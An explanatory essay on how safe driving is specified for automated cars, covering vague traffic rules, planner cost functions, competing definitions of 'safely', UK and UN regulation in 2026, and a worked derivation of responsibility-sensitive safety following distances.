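# Specifying safe driving for automated cars: vague goals, formal rules and the minds of other road users

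## What has to be specified when a car drives itself

An automated car is one whose software does all the driving, at least within set limits. These limits, which the industry calls the "operational design domain", are the roads, weather, speeds and hours for which the makers designed the car. The best-known examples are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. They are no longer rare. In June 2026, a single recall covered nearly 4,000 robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

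A passenger tells a self-driving car little more than where to go. Its makers have to supply the rest of what a human driver brings to a trip by writing a specification, which states what the car must do precisely enough that somebody can check its behaviour. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) points out that proofs, run-time monitors and road tests all need a specification first. A specification for driving is hard to write. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states the "semantic gap", and attributes it to streets too varied to describe in advance, the complexity of the software, and the handover of decisions that people used to make. Where no driver is ready to take over, the specification has to cover every situation, including those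 in which no completely safe action remains.

Carmakers narrow the gap by restricting automated driving to limited conditions, such as a few mapped districts or motorways in good weather. Burton and colleagues note that this reduces what the car can do.

### Sensing, planning and acting

Engineers usually divide the work of an automated car into three steps, sensing, planning and acting, which the car repeats many times a second. In the sensing step, the car collects data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and software uses the data to work out where the car is, what is around it, and how fast and in which direction those things are moving. In the planning step, the software chooses what to do next, from large decisions such as changing lanes down to a path and a speed for the next few seconds. In the acting step, it converts that path and speed into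 commands to the steering, brakes and engine.

The planner has to act sensibly on probabilities from the sensing system, which can be unstable. Burton and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates an 83% chance of a pedestrian in one part of a video frame. In the next frame, which a person could barely distinguish from the first, it estimates 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign.

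Most of the difficulty of specification lies in planning, because the right decision depends on how other people respond. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) observe that this is why people take driving tests on real roads and not on a closed track. They also distinguish functional safety from nominal safety. Functional safety concerns hardware failures and software bugs, such as a dead sensor, a crashed process or a brake command that never arrives. Nominal safety concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when all its parts work properly.

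A car can drive dangerously even when nothing in it malfunctions. Suppose its makers tell the planner only to minimise travel time and never to touch anybody. The car will pass a child at full speed with a hand's breadth to spare, because its sensors and code are working correctly towards the wrong goal. The car industry's main functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals only with hazards from malfunctions, so it doesn't cover this case. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues knew of no standard for safe decisions. Two years later, Burton and colleagues described an extension called "Safety of the Intended Functionality", which at that time concentrated on driver assistance.

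The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart on the road. The June 2026 recall followed several reports of Waymo cars driving past ramp closures into construction sites. A car could do that because it failed to recognise the barriers, or because its software gave too little weight to a closure even though every part worked.

A collision in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 raises the question of nominal safety more directly. A Waymo robotaxi with no safety driver struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school during morning drop-off. The child suffered minor injuries. According to the company's statement, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo added that, according to its own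 peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

If the model is right, that comparison suggests the car reacted well. But it appears to take the approach speed as given, and that speed was itself a decision. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car doing 12 mph needs about half the distance of a car doing 17. Five days after the collision, the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation concerned with that earlier decision. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the purpose is to find out whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", considering the school, the hour and the children nearby. The phrase resembles "reasonable care", the standard by which courts judge human drivers, and is too vague to program into a planner as it stands.

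### Vague words, ambiguous words and missing exceptions

Instructions written for people fail in several different ways when a machine has to follow them, and each failure needs its own repair.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a word as vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. Abeywickrama and colleagues take as their example Rule 163 of the British Highway Code, which tells a driver who has overtaken to move back to the left as soon as possible but not to "cut in". Pulling in one metre ahead of the other car is cutting in and pulling in sixty metres ahead is not, but competent drivers would disagree about some of the gaps in between, and studying the words more closely will not settle the matter. An engineer can replace "cut in" with a number of metres or seconds, but someone must then justify that number, because the rule's wording does not set a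 sharp boundary.

Ambiguity is uncertainty about which meaning an expression carries, which Kennedy, in *Ambiguity and vagueness*, separates from uncertainty about how far a single meaning extends. The instruction "do not pass cyclists in the bus lane" may forbid the car to use the bus lane for passing, or it may forbid passing cyclists who are riding in the bus lane. Groucho Marx's line about shooting an elephant in his pyjamas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the same grammatical ambiguity. Ambiguity is the easiest of these problems to fix, since the author can ask what was meant and rewrite the sentence. But if it goes unnoticed, two programmers may implement different readings.

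Other rules, such as "Do not cross a solid line", are ordinarily clear but have exceptions that nobody wrote down. Gerdes and Thornton (2016) note in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* that city drivers routinely cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked vehicle, and few people expect them to wait behind it until its driver returns.

Lawyers have argued over such cases since 1958, when H.L.A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park (Schauer, 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones around it. Fuller replied that the words of a rule can never decide a case by themselves, and gave the example of a military truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial. Later writers added more examples, including an ambulance, a pushchair and a wheelchair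 in *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999). The ambulance is the most instructive example for an engineer because it shows that a sharper definition of "vehicle" would not fix the rule, since an ambulance is clearly a vehicle and the rule needs an exception for it.

Hart and his followers thought that legal rules must always stay open to exceptions of this sort. Schauer (2011) argues in *On the Open Texture of Law* that they were mistaken. If he is right, carmakers may lawfully and coherently treat the solid line as absolute, but their cars will then wait behind the van.

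### Constraints and costs

Once the makers have settled on a meaning, they can put it into the planner as either a constraint or a cost. A constraint is a condition that the chosen motion must satisfy, whatever the car would gain by breaking it. A cost is a number that the planner tries to keep low and can trade against other costs.

Gerdes and Thornton illustrate costs with a car that should follow a desired path without jerking the wheel. The planner looks ahead at N moments and predicts, for each moment i, the distance e(i) between the car and the path, and the steering angle δ(i). It then picks the steering commands that make the total J as small as possible:

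J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(i+1) − δ(i)|

The first sum penalizes straying from the path, and squaring makes one large error count more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. The second sum penalizes changes in the steering angle. The designers choose the weights C₁ and C₂.

An invented example shows what the weights do. A gust has pushed the car half a metre off its path, and the planner compares two corrections over three moments. The sharp correction gives errors of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 metres with steering angles of 0, 4 and 0 degrees. The gentle one gives errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 metres with angles of 0, 1 and 0 degrees.

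| | Sharp correction | Gentle correction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Sum of steering changes | 8 | 2 |
| J with C₁ = 100, C₂ = 1 | 34 | 52 |
| J with C₁ = 100, C₂ = 5 | 66 | 60 |

For the same car on the same road, the planner chooses the sharp correction when the steering weight C₂ is below 4 and the gentle one when it is above 4. A designer who picks 5 instead of 3 has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, how much straying to accept for a smooth ride.

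Gerdes and Thornton advise against handling collisions in the same way, with an enormous weight. When one weight is many orders of magnitude larger than the others, the arithmetic becomes unreliable, and the car may make extreme or rapidly changing movements. Combining everything into a single total also hides the order of importance. They prefer a constraint that limits the planner to paths that hit nobody, however abrupt the steering. The planner then looks for the smoothest of these paths.

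Each constraint the designers add makes it more likely that sometimes no path will satisfy them all, and the planner must still choose a path. The usual remedy is a soft constraint, which is binding when a permitted path exists and otherwise becomes a very large penalty on paths that violate it.

Treating lane boundaries as hard or soft constraints changes how a car behaves. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car that meets an obstacle blocking its lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. When they made the boundaries hard constraints, the car stopped and stayed there. When they softened the boundaries, it went round the obstacle, either on the left where the road allowed passing and no traffic was coming, or over the shoulder where the other lane was too dangerous.

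### Other road users and their minds

An automated car drives in mixed traffic, which means it shares the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who make their own decisions. Some rules of the road refer directly to what those people will do. Under the Highway Code, for example, drivers should not "pull out into traffic so as to cause another driver to slow down". Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that nobody can specify this rule properly without making assumptions about the other driver. If an assumption is wrong, the case for the car's safety no longer holds. Burton and colleagues also expect human behaviour to adapt as automated cars become common.

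People deal with one another using what psychologists call a theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to predict their actions from these. The Open University's *Animal understanding of human goals and intentions* credits Premack and Woodruff (1978) with coining the term in their study of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because assuming them lets an observer predict behaviour.

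Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach in one of four ways. The trainer froze the last seconds of the tape, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her hints. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, compared with about 12 expected from guessing. All three errors were on the problem in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box before he could move it.

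Premack and Woodruff thought that the chimpanzee Sarah understood what the man wanted and knew, but they conceded that their first experiment could not prove it. She might have been completing a familiar sequence of events, or choosing what she would have done in his place. A similar doubt applies to software that forecasts traffic. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reports that Waymo uses both fast and slow forms of AI to predict what other road users will do. A program may use data on thousands of similar cars that slowed down to predict correctly that a driver will give way, without representing what the driver wants or believes.

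Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. A pedestrian may step off the kerb because she believes the driver has seen her, and a driver who knows this has a belief about her belief. Premack and Woodruff put the comfortable limit for people at about four such steps.

### A double-parked van

An ordinary situation can involve all of this. A street has a single lane in each direction, with parked cars along both kerbs and a solid line down the middle. A delivery van has stopped beside the parked cars, blocking an automated car's lane. Another car is coming the other way, and a pedestrian about to step out may be hidden behind the tall van. The automated car's passenger wants a safe, legal and comfortable trip to the station.

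To reach its destination, the car should pass the van blocking its lane at the first opportunity. There is no way to know how long the van will stay, and waiting prolongs the blockage for everyone behind. Read literally, however, the law forbids the car to cross the solid line, so it must wait until the van leaves. An early, shallow swerve at a steady speed would be the most comfortable way to pass, but it is a poor way to approach a place where somebody may step out. Edging forward to see round the van, and stopping each time the view is still blocked, is uncomfortable for the passenger. Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics put a robot's duties in a fixed order of priority, and many of his stories are about how such an order breaks down in real situations.

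Even safety considerations can conflict with each other. Leaving plenty of room beside the van helps protect the hidden pedestrian, but the only room is across the line, in the path of the oncoming car. Whether that car leaves a usable gap depends partly on its driver, who may slow down to let the automated car through or may not have noticed that it needs to pull out. Going slowly also helps protect the pedestrian, but it keeps the automated car in the wrong lane for longer. If passing the van means spending 20 metres there, the car is exposed for about four and a half seconds at 10 mph and little more than two at 20 mph. At 20 mph, however, it would need four times the distance to brake for the pedestrian.

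## Choosing what "safely" is to mean

A passenger who asks a car to drive safely could mean at least five things: that nothing the car does can ever lead to a crash, that such cars crash less often than human drivers on average, that the car poses no unreasonable risk, that it is never at fault, or that it drives as well as a careful and competent person. Engineers have to know which meaning applies, because a single manoeuvre can satisfy one and violate another.

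### No crash can ever follow

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it at any future time, and they use an example to show that no car can meet this standard. A car is driving in the middle of a motorway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. If the driver on its left swerves towards it, the car cannot escape by steering away, braking or accelerating, because the other cars are in the way. It cannot rule out a crash through its own actions, because the crash depends on what the other drivers do.

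A stricter rule that the car must never let anyone surround it would not help. The car could comply only by staying off the road, because other drivers can pull alongside whenever they like and can run into even a stationary car.

Absolute safety is impossible because a car would have to avoid accidents whatever other people did. It is more realistic to promise safety only while others behave within stated limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues still want to prove that no accidents would happen, but only if everyone on the road followed their rules.

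The British government also considers zero collisions unrealistic, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles. It nevertheless bases its road safety strategy on the idea that deaths and serious injuries are avoidable even though human error is not. That works as a goal for designers of roads and vehicles, but an examiner can't use "no crash can ever follow" as the test for approving cars, because every car would fail it.

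### Fewer crashes than human drivers on average

The car industry calls this standard "positive risk balance". It is attractive because it counts deaths and injuries, which people most want to avoid, and leaves engineers free to prevent them however they can. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, report that Waymo and its former competitor Cruise both relied mainly on this standard when telling the public how safe their cars were.

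Roads can become safer on average while becoming more dangerous for some people. Koopman and Widen imagine that automated cars halve the number of road deaths but double the number of pedestrians killed. If 1,000 people a year died before, including 200 pedestrians, then 500 would die afterwards, including 400 pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 800 to 100, but pedestrians would have good reason to object.

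The result also depends on what the automated car is compared with. "Human drivers" include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so beating their average may not be very impressive. Some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. Koopman and Widen point out that public transport is far safer than driving, so moving these passengers into robotaxis that are only as safe as human-driven cars could increase the number of deaths.

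Nobody can confirm a crash rate before the cars have driven a great many miles. This is one reason the Department for Transport decided against a numerical target in its draft principles, as it expects British trials to be too small for statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Its other reasons include that crash rates differ between types of road and that some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. The department cites Waymo's finding of 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles in the United States, but cautions that results may differ for other companies and on British roads.

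Even a perfectly measured average describes thousands of trips together, so the planner can't work out from it how fast to pass one particular van.

### No unreasonable risk

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable "in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". ISO 21448, the 2022 standard for Safety of the Intended Functionality, applies the same definition to harm from incomplete requirements and technical limitations. It therefore covers bad decisions that an automated car makes when all its parts are working.

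Under this standard, a car with an excellent overall record can still fail because of one dangerous behavior. A car that drives very well except when children are getting off a school bus might easily be safer than the average human driver, but the risk to those children would still be unreasonable.

Koopman and Widen explain that, in practice, carmakers tend to list the hazards, reduce the risk from each one until it is acceptable, and then consider the car safe. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add up the remaining risks, though the total can be large. If a car has a thousand hazards, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of killing somebody, the total is about one in a million per hour, which is the figure Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give for human drivers. There may also be thousands of hazards so rare that the carmakers never thought to list them.

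UL 4600, an American standard written for automated cars, strongly recommends adding the risks together. It defines a safe car as one whose remaining risk is acceptable according to its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe for a given use and environment. But the makers write the safety case, so they decide what counts as acceptable.

### Never at fault

If a car can't avoid every crash, its makers can try to ensure it never causes one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues adopt this goal and add that the car should be cautious enough to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. Fault, unlike a crash rate, can be judged for each manoeuvre.

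They start from the law of negligence, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. An injured person who sues a driver has to show that the driver owed them this duty, breached it, and thereby caused the injury. The court compares the driver with a reasonable person in the same circumstances and makes little allowance for personal shortcomings. In the English case *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), for example, the Court of Appeal held a learner to the standard of a qualified driver.

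What reasonable care requires depends on how likely an accident was, how bad it could have been, and how much effort it would have taken to prevent it. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. A person is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Slowing from 15 to 10 mph over 20 metres costs a car about a second and a half. That is a small burden, and outside a school at the end of the day it is clearly worth bearing. On the same street at midnight, P is so much lower that keeping to 15 mph may be perfectly reasonable.

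No legislature could write down P for every street, hour and kind of weather, so courts decide what reasonable care required case by case, after hearing what the driver could see and should have foreseen. Earlier decisions guide later ones, but the facts are never quite the same. Human drivers can manage with a duty that courts define afterwards, but an automated car's planner needs numbers beforehand.

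Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose to supply those numbers with responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of formulas that interpret the duty of care. They require the interpretation to agree with how people understand the law, to permit driving agile enough not to block traffic or confuse others, and to let engineers prove that a car complies with it. They leave RSS's parameter values to discussions with regulators.

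A car can be dangerous without being blamed for crashes. If it often brakes hard for no reason, the drivers behind will sometimes run into it, and insurers will usually blame them for following too closely. Assigning blame for a whole crash can also obscure the individual decisions within it. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi braked hard and stopped, but then lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging them underneath. The other driver may have started the accident, but the robotaxi made the decision to pull over.

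### As good as a careful and competent driver

British law already judges human drivers by whether they are careful and competent, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes. This standard is higher than the average driver's, who may be competent but not always careful. An examiner can also apply it by watching a car approach a junction, long before there is enough data to calculate a crash rate.

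This driver is hard to define. When the Department for Transport asked the public and the industry, people readily listed behaviours such as anticipating hazards and driving smoothly, but no clear definition emerged. For automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority defines the careful and competent driver more concretely, as somebody good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. British officials are adapting the framework that examiners use in driving tests.

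In an earlier British consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it. Some critics think it is too low for a machine that never gets tired or drunk. Supporters reply that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that a stricter one would delay the benefits of cars that are already better than the average driver. One respondent worried that human drivers would become more aggressive around automated cars that were too cautious.

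An automated car can match a human driver overall and still do worse in some situations. It can watch all directions at once, which no human can. But Koopman and Widen warn that if its training data contain too few people in yellow clothing, it may not recognise a construction worker in yellow as somebody directing traffic, or even as a person. A careful human would hardly ever make that mistake. An examiner therefore has to decide whether strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another.

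### Harms that crash counts miss

An automated car that is unsure what to do will often stop, since a stationary car is unlikely to hit anybody. But if it stops in front of an ambulance, somebody waiting for help may suffer, and that harm would not be included in a crash count because there was no collision.

Koopman and Widen report that San Francisco's emergency services initially recorded at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and that the fire department later raised the count to 74. Nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents harmed a person, so they are evidence that a risk exists but not of how large it is. But they delayed crews and distracted them from the emergency. Other robotaxis dragged fallen power lines and barrier tape down a street. Another time, a line of them stopped, apparently because a concert had overloaded the mobile phone network.

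Koopman and Widen conclude that engineers should stop treating safety only as minimizing risk. They redefine the main terms as follows.

- A loss is any adverse outcome, including damage to property or the environment and "negative societal externalities" such as a blocked fire engine. It remains a loss whoever is to blame.
- Risk combines the probability of a loss, or of a pattern of losses, with its importance to the people affected. Many small harms to the same neighbourhood can therefore matter more than their simple sum.
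- A safety constraint is a limit that those people's requirements place on risk or on some other aspect of the system.
- A car is acceptably safe if it meets all its safety constraints, as shown by a safety case.

One constraint might require the car to leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk its software estimates. Another might keep it off a road where a robotaxi has already got stuck. The list of constraints can also include a better average safety record than human drivers' and the absence of unreasonable risk, so a car would have to satisfy several of the five meanings of "safely" at once.

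Koopman and Widen also drop the phrase that limits a safety case to "a given environment". If heavy rain falls unexpectedly, a car designed for dry weather is outside its operating limits but still on the road with other people. Under their definitions, its makers remain responsible for making sure it responds acceptably.

Their proposal makes overlooked harms visible, but somebody has to decide whose requirements count. A fire crew wants a stopped robotaxi out of the lane at once, while a cyclist beside the car wants it to stay where it is. The definitions require the car to satisfy both and provide no way to choose when it can't.

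### The legal wording in late 2026

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) defines both "safely" and "legally". A car drives itself safely if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and legally if it travels with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". In deciding what is acceptably safe, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The government must frame these principles with the aims that authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads should be safer with these cars than without them. The second aim is broad enough to take account of passengers who switch from buses to robotaxis.

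These provisions were not yet in force in June 2026, when the government published a draft of the statement. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September, and the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The transport secretary can't authorise any automated car under the Act until both Houses approve the statement.

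In the draft, the Department for Transport set the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers, and chose not to go higher. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, behaving predictably, interacting safely with emergency services, and avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. They leave open what to do when two principles conflict, and a phrase such as "contextually appropriate action" leaves the choice of action to whoever applies it. The Act itself also treats traffic infractions inconsistently. A car can pass the test with an acceptably low risk of committing an infraction, but a single infraction allows the transport secretary to suspend or withdraw its authorisation.

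The United Nations rules on automated driving use a similar standard. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted the same requirements under two international agreements, from 1958 and 1998. Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept one another's approvals. According to the Department for Transport, the draft regulation requires an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and free from unreasonable risk.

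The UN regulation on driverless vehicles is still a draft in late 2026, and it can't come into force under the 1958 agreement before the end of January 2027. The agreement's members have six months from the formal notification of 30 July to object, and the regulation takes effect only if no more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month.

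The UN text leaves the careful driver almost as undefined as the British text does. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN text relies on a safety case and prescribes no single performance measure. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the concept, and would treat no approach as better than another, so two manufacturers could measure their cars against quite different ideas of a careful driver.

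In the United States, NHTSA acts against a vehicle that breaks a federal safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. As Koopman and Widen explain, the federal standards mostly test particular features of conventional vehicles, so questions about how an automated car drives usually fall under the defect rule. One recall concerned an automation system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. "Unreasonable" has no numerical threshold, and NHTSA usually identifies a defect from a pattern of incidents after the cars are on the road.

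A possible federal standard for automated driving is at an early stage. NHTSA asked in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published in January, whether the draft UN rules were technically feasible, whether they conflicted with existing American standards, and how they might affect innovation. The United States belongs to the 1998 agreement, whose members are expected to begin the process of adopting such rules into national law but may decide against adoption at the end of it. The vote in June therefore did not by itself change what an American robotaxi must do. Even if NHTSA adopted the text unchanged, someone would still have to define the competent and careful driver.

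### Passing the van at 15 mph

Suppose the automated car passes the double-parked van at 15 mph. It is in the other lane for three seconds and travels 20 metres in that time. The oncoming car, travelling at 30 mph, is 100 metres away when the automated car pulls out and about 40 metres away when the automated car returns to its lane. The danger is that a pedestrian might step out from behind the van when the automated car is five metres away. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 6.6 metres to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian at about 10 mph.

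Suppose also that human drivers usually pass such vans at 20 mph and hit more people, and that a court would blame a pedestrian who stepped out without looking. The table covers only safety, so it leaves out the solid line, which is a legal question.

| Meaning of "safely" | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No crash can ever follow | Fails | A pedestrian could step out, or the oncoming driver could swerve |
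| Fewer crashes than human drivers on average | Passes | Repeated over many trips, this manoeuvre injures fewer people than human driving does |
| No unreasonable risk | Undecided | Nobody has fixed an acceptable chance of hitting a pedestrian at 10 mph |
| Never at fault | Passes | The pedestrian would bear the blame |
| As good as a careful and competent driver | Fails | Such a driver would slow down more where the van blocks the view |

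The verdicts depend on the assumptions as well as the definitions. Outside a primary school, a court would probably expect a driver to foresee that a child might run out, and the car would then be at fault too.

Slowing to 10 mph would let the car stop in 3.7 metres, soon enough to avoid hitting the pedestrian. But the pass would take four and a half seconds, and the gap to the oncoming car at the end would be 20 metres instead of 40. Waiting behind the van avoids both dangers, but if an ambulance comes up the street, two vehicles will be blocking the lane.

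## Turning "keep a safe distance" into a formula

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Mobileye published in 2017, converts the goal of never being at fault into distances that a planner can calculate. Its simplest formula covers one car following another in a single lane. Most people blame the rear driver for a collision, unless the front car was rolling backwards down a hill. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues exclude that case and ask how much room the rear car needs to never hit the front car.

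### Deriving the following distance

The formula is based on a bad case. The front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The rear car takes a moment to respond and accelerates during that moment. Then it brakes only as hard as its makers have guaranteed. The gap is long enough if the rear car still stops behind the front one.

The calculation uses these quantities:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, in metres per second.
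- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the rear car's response time, in seconds.
- a is the hardest that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car guarantees once it has responded.
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car allows for in the front car.

During the response time, the rear car covers v_r·ρ metres at its original speed and another ½·a·ρ² metres because it is accelerating. By the end it is travelling at v_r + ρ·a. A car that brakes steadily at a rate b from a speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the rear car needs a further (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min). Meanwhile the front car moves forward v_f²/(2·b_max) metres before it stops, which leaves that much more road for the rear car. Subtracting this from the rear car's total gives the minimum gap:

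d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

If the front car is much faster, the result can be negative, and the minimum distance is then zero. A car doing 10 m/s could be almost touching the back of one doing 30 m/s without any danger of running into it.

The formula compares only the positions where the two cars stop, but they might touch earlier, while both are still moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the cars reach the same speed, the front one slows down faster, so the gap keeps shrinking and is smallest when both have stopped.

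Without that assumption the formula can fail. Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s, the response time is half a second, and a is 3 m/s². The rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 6. The formula gives a gap of 2.4 metres, but the rear car would gain 6.2 metres on the front one before slowing to the same speed, so they collide within a second. This matters because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also suggest a higher b_min for automated cars, on the grounds that they can brake more effectively than a typical human driver.

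### The gap at motorway speed

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². If the rear car guarantees at least 4 m/s² of braking, it covers up to 15.4 metres while responding and 124.0 metres while braking. The front car needs 56.3 metres to stop, so the minimum gap is about 83 metres.

| Rule | Gap at 30 m/s | Time to cover the gap |
|---|---|---|
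| RSS, b_min = 4, b_max = 8 | 83 m | 2.8 s |
| RSS, b_min = 6, b_max = 8 | 42 m | 1.4 s |
| RSS, b_min = 4, no limit on the front car's braking | 139 m | 4.6 s |
| Two-second gap | 60 m | 2.0 s |

The two-second gap that driving instructors teach lies in the middle of this range. It satisfies the formula only if the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 4.9 m/s² or more. At half the speed, 15 m/s, a two-second gap is long enough even with b_min = 4 m/s², because the formula requires 28 metres and the gap is 30 metres. The result depends on speed because braking distances grow with the square of speed, while a fixed time gap grows only in proportion to it.

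*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the method for logicians and computer scientists, quotes other sample values: a response time of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 and 8 m/s². These give a safe distance of about 70 metres. Hasuo treats b_min as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so choosing its value involves passengers' comfort as well as safety.

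"Keep a safe distance" was vague because competent drivers disagree about where a safe gap ends. The formula has no borderline cases once its values are set, but people can still disagree about which values to choose. Physics cannot resolve that disagreement, because the rear car cannot measure how good the front car's brakes are. If b_max, the assumed limit on the front car's braking, is set high, the front car will seldom exceed it, but the rear car will drive very defensively. With no limit at all, the rear car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still.

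Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the parameters, because the values determine what every driver, human or automated, may assume about everyone else. They would allow different values for wet, icy and snowy roads, and for automated cars and human drivers.

### The proper response

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than d. The rear car must then follow a "proper response". For the first ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder for as long as the danger lasts. If it stops and the gap is still too short, it must not set off again. The front car's only duty is not to brake harder than b_max.

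Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following these instructions never hits the one in front. An inductive proof shows that something is true at the first stage, and that if it is true at one stage, it is also true at the next. Here the stages are stretches of a drive, each beginning with a safe gap.

The cars cannot collide while the gap is safe, because the gap would have to become dangerous first. At the moment it becomes dangerous, it is still d metres long, which is enough for the rear car to stop in time even in the bad case described above. The proper response therefore ends when either the gap becomes safe again or the rear car stops without touching anything and waits until it may move. In both cases a new stage begins with a safe gap, and the same reasoning applies to it, however long the journey.

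Because of the proof, an examiner doesn't have to imagine everything that might happen later in a drive. As Hasuo puts it, RSS reduces a question about future safety to a condition that someone can check now from the current positions and speeds.

The car works out its response to each of the other vehicles separately. Each response limits how much the car may accelerate, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. This works only because no rule requires the car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider adding a duty for a front car to speed up a little when somebody approaches fast from behind, as a thoughtful driver might. The car could then have to accelerate because of the vehicle behind and brake because of the one ahead. They leave the duty out to keep the calculation quick and the proof intact.

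### Five rules for the rest of the road

The following distance covers one of five "common sense" rules in RSS:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Leave other cars enough room when cutting in.
3. "Right of way is given, not taken."
4. Take extra care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one.

The rule about cutting in uses a second distance, measured sideways. It leaves room for both cars to drift towards each other during the response time and then correct their course, plus a small margin because no car holds a perfectly straight line. A situation counts as dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so two cars may drive side by side in neighbouring lanes. A driver changing lanes must keep the sideways distance while the lengthwise gap is shorter than d.

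The formula defines "cut in" exactly, where the Highway Code's use of the phrase left a range of gaps open to dispute. But with the wrong parameters, it gives the wrong answer even in clear cases. For example, a car might overtake at 33 m/s and pull in 60 metres ahead of a car doing 30 m/s. This is not cutting in by any ordinary standard, but it breaks the rule if b_min is 4 m/s², because the minimum gap is then 71 metres.

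Two cars that face each other in the same lane need enough room for both to stop. The formula adds their two stopping distances, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the car on the wrong side of the road to brake harder. In the double-parked van example, that is the automated car, which passes the van at 15 mph while another car approaches at 30 mph. With the same response time and acceleration as before, and braking of 4 m/s² for the automated car and 3 m/s² for the oncoming one, the minimum distance is 56 metres. The cars start 100 metres apart and are 40 metres apart at the end of the pass, so the situation becomes dangerous about 0.8 seconds before the automated car is back in its lane. It should have waited for a gap of about 117 metres.

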